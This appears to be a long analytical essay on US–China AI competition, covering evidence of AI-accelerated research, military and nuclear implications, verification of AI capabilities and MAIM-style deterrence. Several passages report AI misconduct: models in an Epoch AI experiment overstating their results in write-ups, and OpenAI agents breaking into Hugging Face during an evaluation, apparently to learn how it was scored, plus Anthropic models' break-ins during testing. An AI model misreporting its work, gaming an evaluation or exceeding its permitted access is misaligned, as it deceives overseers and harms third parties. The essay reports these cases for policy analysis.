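The best evidence that AI progress has begun to speed up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

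These figures are very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. The tests mostly involve tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

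Google DeepMind, by contrast, found in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International published his remarks on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

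The two accounts may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models. The October measurements are better evidence than an interview, but they show only that AI had not yet visibly sped up progress at one company.

The tasks that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. So most of the acceleration would come when AI took over the last tasks that need people.

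People remain central to AI research at OpenAI, although its agents are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the agents could complete by themselves rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

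Inventing new methods may be one of the last parts of AI research to be automated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI models could do this. The experimenters asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in a paper the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best result was 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent.

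This is only one technique, and it does not contradict METR's finding, since an assistant can speed up researchers without having original ideas. But it is a reason to doubt that AI could already sustain rapid progress alone. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

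Whether China could match an American acceleration depends partly on chips. Moonshot, a Chinese company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 days after the analysis firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor" to reach the frontier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes a Google DeepMind employee, Anika Somaia, who argues that a small company with good judgement can train such a model even if it cannot afford to run it for many users. That would help China little in a race to automate research, because a company would need to run thousands of copies of its model as researchers and supply each with chips for experiments.

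The next few generations of models should help settle the question. If the leader's advantage compounds, each new Chinese model will lag by longer at release than the one before, on tests that neither side has trained on. If Chinese companies instead show the same acceleration a few months after the Americans, the lag will stay the same length, and its importance will depend on how fast both are improving. A model that repeatedly invented methods as good as the best human ones would be strong evidence that a very large acceleration was close.

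### From better AI to military power

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" among five hard security problems that AGI poses. These might include a cyberweapon that disables an enemy's whole command system or a swarm of drones that no army can resist. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such weapons are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

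His main reason is that turning an idea into a working weapon takes a lot of work. Even if AI produced a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, people would have to build factories, organise production and train units. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions on which organisations have conflicting interests. He therefore expects the most important military effects to depend on which country best uses AI to improve its defence industry. Advocates of a decisive lead could reply that AI would eventually make those decisions and run the factories too. But somebody would have to build the automated factories first, which would give a rival time to respond.

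A lead is worth only what remains of it after this delay. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs 18 months to put a new AI capability into service, while China needs 12. Both countries would then have it in service at the same time. If the United States were 24 months ahead, its forces would have the capability to themselves for 18 months. The gaps Raschka and Epoch AI measured could easily disappear this way, but the lead Anthropic recommends probably would not.

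Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at RAND, divide AI's possible effects on warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They suggest that the American armed forces might need to change important aspects of how they operate to exploit AI, so the country with the best models might not benefit most. If AI made thousands of cheap drones more useful than a few excellent aircraft, for instance, the advantage could go to the country with more drone factories. A model that can spot a missile launcher in a satellite image can also help to design a decoy that looks like one.

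Fearon expects AI to favour the defender in land warfare, because better sensors and targeting help both armies but the attacker has to cross open ground. He also thinks that if both sides can penetrate each other's networks, neither can be sure its own systems will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. He is less confident about a one-sided advantage. If a state could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while.

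Cryptography shows how knowledge could be useful without factories. In early December 2026, Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* summarised a New York Times report that the National Security Agency, the American government's main codebreaking agency, had made this request. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

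The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and outsiders cannot yet judge how useful the weaknesses would be to an intelligence service. But a few people in two companies and one government now know things that a rival might badly want. A method of breaking an important cipher comes closer to a wonder weapon than a better drone does, because it could be ready to use almost as soon as someone discovered it and could reveal an enemy's plans before a battle without the enemy knowing.

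The value of a codebreaking advantage would probably not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Google DeepMind's announcement in November that its agents had helped to find two weaknesses in an old form of encryption supports her argument, since it means three rival companies made progress on similar problems within weeks. A codebreaker also risks losing its advantage by using it, because an enemy whose plans keep failing will suspect its ciphers and change them. Any old messages the codebreaker has recorded will still be readable.

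The Modern War Institute essay gives a historical reason for caution about sudden military gains. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, it notes that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them has often mattered more than its ability to invent them. AI might spread faster because software is easy to copy, and realistic exercises could show whether it does. A large lead in AI would be a large military advantage if forces with the newest models regularly beat equally large and well-equipped forces whose models were a year older, but not if training, tactics or the number of drones usually decided the result.

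### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

A state that could win any conventional war would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Fearon argues that to escape it, the state would need either a first strike that destroyed essentially all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and he doubts that AI could provide either. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubt that AI will soon free a nuclear power from the threat of retaliation.

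A calculation shows why the standard is so high. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers, each carrying one warhead, and a first strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of them. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. The calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but a single mistake by the attacker, such as using a sensor that misses one type of launcher, could save dozens of them.

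Submarines are the hardest of these forces to find. AI might detect them by combining faint signals, such as small changes in water temperature and swirling wakes. But an attacker would have to find and track every missile submarine at sea, then destroy them all at almost the same moment, because the first explosion could prompt the surviving submarines to fire. Chinese analysts have discussed using large numbers of underwater drones to follow American submarines through narrow passages, so the United States could also lose this competition.

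Defenders could respond in several ways. The Modern War Institute essay suggests underwater drones that imitate the movements and signals of a real submarine. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

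Mobile land-based missiles can move after an attacker finds them. If the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a launcher drives away at 60 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres if roads allow. Faster image analysis does not shorten the flight, so the attacker would need to watch every launcher continuously and redirect each missile on its way.

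Decoys make this much harder. Suppose a defender adds 900 decoys that the attacker cannot tell apart from its 100 real launchers. If the attacker has 500 warheads, about 50 launchers survive even if every warhead destroys its target. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signals of real equipment. AI could help expose such decoys, but it could also help make better ones. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be beyond any possible computer, because the information is incomplete and the problem too complex. That is a very strong claim, and the rest of Fearon's argument does not depend on it.

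Missile defences would then have to stop the surviving warheads. If the attacker in the example without decoys could also intercept 90 per cent of them, there would still be about a 39 per cent chance that at least one got through. Those odds might shift the balance of resolve in a crisis, but few leaders would accept such a chance of losing a city, even if they trusted an untested system to perform that well.

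The defender could also avoid the interceptors. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys could accompany them. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

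### Attacking the command system

An attacker might not have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 separate systems on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea, so an attacker could use AI to look for flaws in many places. It could then try to disable communications, send false orders or feed false data to warning systems.

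The usual defence is to keep the most important computers off any network, which Fearon thinks states would do more strictly if AI made hacking easier. For messages that must be sent by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If the codes are truly random and both sides use each one only once, no amount of computing power can break them, so even a large advance in codebreaking need not expose nuclear orders. Cyberattacks on communications would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

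A state could also set up its forces to retaliate without an order from its leaders. Russia reportedly still has a semi-automated Soviet system, Perimeter, that would pass on launch authority if an attack cut off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

Such measures make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more dangerous. Smuggled weapons would be very hard to monitor or recall, and an automatic system could respond to a false alarm. AI also poses risks when people still control the command system. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that AI will leave commanders less time to think and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's advice over their own judgement. He proposes talks on automated "firebreaks"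 that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. So Fearon could be right that a state can preserve its second strike, but the steps it takes to do so could make nuclear war more likely.

### How many weapons are enough

A small surviving force can protect a country from conquest. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it now cannot safely invade and has had no noticeable success in forcing North Korea to give up its weapons. North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, which weakens the example somewhat.

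Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, his version of Schelling's competition in risk-taking. AI could make a state much stronger in a conventional war without making it willing to risk more in a nuclear crisis. A weaker state would probably accept more risk than its stronger rival if its own survival were at stake. Over something less important to it, such as a disputed island, the weaker state might back down early, and superior conventional forces could then decide the outcome. A large lead in AI could therefore bring considerable power without being decisive.

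Fearon accepts that his argument would fail against some imaginable kinds of AI, such as a system that could take control of the minds of an enemy's generals, though he thinks such a power would also create much bigger problems. People who expect superintelligence may feel that he concedes too much, because they think it would find methods nobody has imagined. But no evidence could refute a claim about unlimited powers, and such a claim gives a government little guidance about which defences to build.

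A more practical objection is that the defender might run out of time. A state can disperse its launchers in hours and make decoys in months, but new submarines take many years. If automated research let the leader develop and deploy a new way of finding submarines within a few months, the defender might have to rely on the measures it already had. The survival of its nuclear forces therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances and how quickly armed forces can use those advances.

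Each nuclear power can test whether its own forces can be tracked. A navy could have its analysts, using the best AI and every available sensor, try to track all its missile submarines for several months while the crews used decoys. If the analysts regularly lost some of the submarines, a rival probably would too. If they could continuously track every submarine and mobile launcher despite new countermeasures, that would be the clearest warning that the country's second-strike capability was in danger. But the government would have strong reasons to keep such a result secret, so its rivals would have to guess.

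## Can rivals see how far the other has got?

Guesswork weakens deterrence because a threat works only if the penalty depends on what the rival does. Suppose state B will attack state A's AI projects if it believes A has crossed a red line, and the attack would do 100 units of damage. If B's intelligence is perfect, A loses 100 by crossing the line and nothing by holding back. But suppose B detects 70 per cent of crossings and also raises a false alarm 50 per cent of the time when A holds back. A then expects to lose 70 if it crosses and 50 if it does not, so the threat deters no better than a guaranteed penalty of 20 for crossing.

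In general, the deterrent effect is (h − f)L, where h is the chance that B detects a real crossing, f is the chance of a false alarm and L is A's loss from the attack. B can raise L by threatening a more destructive attack, but this also raises A's expected loss when A has not crossed.

B needs to know what facilities A has, what A's AI can do and what A intends to do with it. In the Cold War, one photograph could largely answer all three questions. Analysts who saw a missile silo knew roughly how much damage the missile could do, and they had little doubt about its purpose. A satellite can photograph a data centre just as easily, but the picture shows only the building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, not whether the models inside are mediocre or the best in the world.

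### Arnold's observability argument

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold set out this problem for MAIM in AI Frontiers in August 2025. An intelligence service might miss real progress, such as a powerful new model design, and the rival state would then reach superintelligence unopposed. Or it might raise a false alarm. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American analysts wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington orders sabotage, and China retaliates.

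Arnold expects such errors partly because governments may watch the wrong things. MAIM's proponents emphasise chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

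This was certainly a failure of forecasting, but a fairly harmless one, because R1 was about four months behind the best closed models and DeepSeek published its weights, so American researchers could immediately test what it could do. Arnold's argument is more worrying when applied to secret projects than his example suggests, because a company that wanted to hide a breakthrough would not publish it.

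Progress could also be too sudden for anyone to respond. If an intelligence service needs three months to notice a development, confirm it and convince its government, and the dangerous stage of a project lasts a year, the government has nine months to act. If that stage lasts two months, the warning comes too late. Arnold fears that governments foreseeing this will attack on early, ambiguous evidence, and that each will expect the other to do so.

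Watching a rival more closely is difficult and can be dangerous. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, many of them at several sites, so a rival needs many spies. A stolen file that shows how far a project has got may also help the thief catch up, and the victim cannot tell why it was stolen. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to plant false evidence that it is behind.

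Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead, so she suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Transparency would help, but speed alone would make Arnold's problem worse because analysts would have less time to interpret each piece of evidence.

Poor visibility is a problem in any AI race, as Hendrycks and Khoja reply when critics warn that MAIM could lead to mistaken attacks. A state that wants a two-year lead has to know how far its rival has got, and Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium also requires detailed intelligence. But the consequences of a mistake differ by policy. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is ahead will probably spend more on AI if it is racing, can demand an inspection if it has an agreement, and may order an attack under MAIM. Hendrycks and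 Khoja want inspections for this reason, but these would help only if inspectors could learn what they need to know.

### Computing power as a measure of capability

Governments like to measure AI by computing power because it leaves physical traces. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that efforts to regulate frontier AI in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that developers would keep scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He warned that companies were already finding other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

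In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer provided strong evidence that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. China's draft export controls use 10^26 operations as one test for a powerful model, so a government relying on that test alone would miss some of the best American models.

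Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that many recent improvements came from better algorithms and that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 operations since June.

A training run of 10^26 operations would also be fairly easy to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so about 32,000 of them could finish the run in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, so a rival would be looking for less than 0.2 per cent of the total. Such a run would stand out more in China, which has fewer chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the best-equipped frontier developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing power,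 so a large stock of chips need not indicate a large frontier project.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, might seem a better guide because it measures the result of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that developers agree on common limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Later OpenAI models have losses below 0.8 and what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

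Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used to compare four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
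| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Pretraining compute can also be a misleading measure of capability. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

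Computing power can still serve as a warning despite these figures. The day after Kaplan posted, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored computers might soon be enough to build a dangerous model. In the same forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had described most Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more computing power. If the strongest took 3 × 10^26 operations and training has since become three times as efficient, repeating that training run would still take 10^26. But if efficiency kept tripling every year, the same model would need only about 10^25 operations two years later, and any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

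The total computing power a company uses for research may be more informative than the size of one training run, because researchers need to test many ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, doubling computing power alone would speed up progress by about 37 per cent. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for growth in Anthropic's research computing power, AI explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. If he is right, a rival could learn a lot from seeing a company move thousands of chips into research, though it would first have to distinguish those chips from the ones serving customers.

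A rival can test any model it can download or buy access to, but a company may not have released its best models. Kaplan's charts date Anthropic's three unreleased models to August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the November model as a marked improvement on the best public one. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. Even a careful Chinese analyst could therefore have missed the acceleration.

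Even with access to a model, evaluators may not be able to measure its abilities well. METR's evaluators work with the models themselves, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### The danger of showing too much

Rivals could reduce this uncertainty by letting each other inspect more, but they seldom do. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is keeping an agreement can also expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their account to AI.

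Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side, and a state that cheats gains 12 if nobody notices and loses 8 if inspectors catch it. A state no longer gains on average by cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. If every ten percentage points of detection expose secrets worth 1, each side loses 6 to the necessary inspections and the agreement is still worthwhile. If they expose secrets worth 3, each side loses 18, which is more than the agreement is worth, so both prefer no agreement even though both would have liked the restraint it offered.

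The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a complete ban would have required inspectors on the ground, who could also have been spies. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

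If instruments had recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors had chosen sites at random, three inspections would have had a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But seismology could not determine what chance of detection was high enough. Daley stresses that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

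The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never settled the matter. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only ones that would have required intrusive inspections. An AI treaty might similarly limit large data centres, which outsiders can see, but not algorithms. Kaplan's figures suggest that such a treaty would leave out much of what makes AI more capable.

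Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station and learn little about the host country's army, but to find out what an AI model was for, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the government's plans for using it. The same model might serve both a bank and an air force. This is a strong objection to inspecting models, but it applies less to a narrower agreement, such as one to declare large training runs, which would expose fewer secrets but also reveal less about capability.

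Companies face the same conflict, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's published evidence show. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defends them partly on the grounds that publishing the reasons for the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap". An American company that withholds this evidence from the American public is very unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors.

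Better technology might not remove the conflict. Daley argues that AI could help inspectors detect more violations from the same records, but could also help them infer more secrets. In the earlier example, a new tool might halve the access needed to detect cheating but double what that access revealed, leaving the agreement no more attractive than before.

### Proposals for verification

Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would announce any training run above a set size in advance. Companies would keep records that they could not alter unnoticed, and a joint technical body would compare these with lists of each country's chips. If the records did not match, inspectors could ask for limited access to a site. Such a treaty would reduce surprises, and it would require less of governments than a ban because it would not cap anyone's progress. The table compares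 its main components with other proposals.

| Method | What it could establish | How far anyone has tested it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big they are | Governments and independent researchers already use them | They cannot show what the chips are computing |
| Records of chip use | Whether a company declared its large training runs | Companies keep such records, but no rival states have exchanged them under a treaty | A state could use chips missing from the official list |
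| Cryptographic reports from chips | That a chip ran approved software, without revealing the data | Commercial chips have a basic version | The inspected state has physical control of the chips |
| Repeating samples of a training run | That a company's training records are genuine | Researchers have tried it on small language models | Inspectors need access to data and code |
| Evaluators inside companies | What unreleased models can do and how fast research is moving | METR has done this at Anthropic | The company controls access and publication |
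| Technical markers on military AI | Whether a system is military or civilian | Nobody has tried it between rivals | A state could leave out the marker |

Cryptographic reports seem the most promising way to show compliance without revealing secrets. But engineers designed the current versions mainly to protect customers from dishonest cloud companies, and a government that owns the data center has much more opportunity to tamper. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server forge the proof that it is running protected software. Chips used to verify a treaty would need much better protection against tampering by their owners.

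Evaluators inside companies can learn the most about capability. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators in its offices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that companies publish how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Beijing could learn more from these figures than from satellite photographs, if it believed them. But the company chooses the evaluators, and a rival government would want some of its own.

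Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI in general. As a precedent, they cite nuclear missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had put the missiles in remote underground silos but still launched space rockets from above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and companies to create similar differences, for example by requiring special hardware or digital watermarks for military AI. However, the superpowers buried their missiles to protect them, and watermarking software would bring no comparable military advantage.

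Both proposals depend on how decisive an AI lead would be. Daley accepts that a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. So verification gets harder to negotiate as progress speeds up and the stakes rise, and is hardest in the sudden race that MAIM's proponents fear.

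### Intent and false alarms

A government that knew exactly what its rival's AI could do would still have to judge how the rival meant to use it. A model that finds software flaws can help repair a power grid or attack one. Promises of restraint are also hard to check. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That gives American investors some reason to believe the company, but Chinese officials may not put much trust in American securities law.

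What officials already believe also affects how they read the evidence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and better measurements may do little to reassure people who haven't decided how large a lead would be enough. Many Americans also described China as catching up or winning, even though tests had consistently put Chinese models behind. Qian thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, or its resources for useful capabilities.

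AI can also produce false evidence about a rival's intentions. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report. It indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The intelligence was false, as CNN reported in September. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that this was a more real danger than the rogue AI that worries the technology industry.

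War was probably not the most likely outcome. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The accusation left China with a lasting grievance. But a forced boarding at sea could have killed people, and Beijing would have had good reason to see it as an unprovoked attack. American commanders would have sincerely believed they were stopping nuclear smuggling. The incident shows that an AI error can start a confrontation even when people make every decision to use force.

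AI agents could also cause a confrontation without anyone ordering an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Biddle notes that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from a leading American AI company. A government operation would have seemed a much more natural explanation than a test that had gone wrong.

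Such accidents also make deliberate attacks harder to attribute. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that an attacker might hope to conceal cyberattacks or subtle sabotage. He adds that an attack small enough to conceal may achieve less. Since the 2026 incidents, an attacker has also been able to admit that its AI broke in and claim it was an accident. Accepting every such excuse would invite more attacks, but a victim that rejected them all would sometimes retaliate for a real accident.

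A guilty government could offer the same excuse through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. To be believed, an honest American government would have to share evidence, such as the agents' instructions and a record of their reasoning. That evidence would also show China how an American company trains and tests its most advanced models.

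## Can the threatened penalty be delivered, and would it be believed?

Even if the United States and China could see exactly how advanced each other's AI was, a threat to sabotage a project would deter only a government that believed it. The state making the threat must be able to do serious damage and must seem willing to accept the consequences. The damage must also outweigh what the target hopes to gain from the project.

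### MIRI's seven conditions

In April 2025, MIRI turned requirements like these into a checklist and found that MAIM does much worse on it than ordinary deterrence. Its example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line there is the start of a large-scale attack, which would be hard to mistake for anything else, and the penalty could include American military intervention and severe economic losses.

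| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's judgement of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Unmet, because general progress in AI can bring dangerous abilities that nobody specifically aimed for |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Unmet, because they would have to notice and respond to a change very quickly |
| Rivals can communicate the red line clearly | Unmet, because AI takes over research gradually |
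| The state making the threat is able to carry it out | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only slow a project |
| It is willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, although smaller ones might first demonstrate its resolve |
| The penalty outweighs the possible gains | Probably unmet if the penalty is only a delay |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

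MIRI considers the red line the biggest problem, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that talks and inspections would make it clearer over time. But a clear line is of little use to a state that can't do much when a rival crosses it.

### How long an attack would delay a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined developer. If someone corrupted a training run, the developer could restore an earlier saved version. A program designed to damage chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware belonging to different organisations, and operators could switch the machines off before it spread far. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its work elsewhere.

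Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Supplies matter because the delay an attack causes depends on how long replacement takes as well as on how much is destroyed. Suppose a project needs another year at its current pace, and its progress is proportional to its computing power. An attack that destroys half its chips delays it by six months if replacements take a year to arrive, and by a full year if they take two. An attack that destroys a tenth of the chips, with replacements after a year, delays it by about five weeks.

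Late attacks cause less delay. If the same project lost half its chips when it was three months from completion, it would finish in six months, long before the replacements came, so the attack would delay it by only three months. This makes MIRI's complaint about a late red line more serious, because a state that waits for unmistakable evidence of automated AI research may have little left to disrupt.

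A three-month delay could still be valuable to a rival that is only three months behind. But if an attack let China catch up, the United States would then have reason to fear losing and could respond with sabotage of its own. Both projects might then continue more slowly, which would give the two governments more time to negotiate but would not deter either of them.

The RAND analysts objected that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeated the point in 2026. This objection is strongest against an attempt to cripple a whole national industry. If American AI depended equally on 300 sites, an attacker would have to disable 150 to halve its computing power, and a campaign on that scale would be a major war. If one dangerous project ran on six equally large campuses, disabling three would halve its computing power.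 The threat is therefore much more believable against a concentrated project, but Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed training to make concentration less necessary.

### The danger to the attacker

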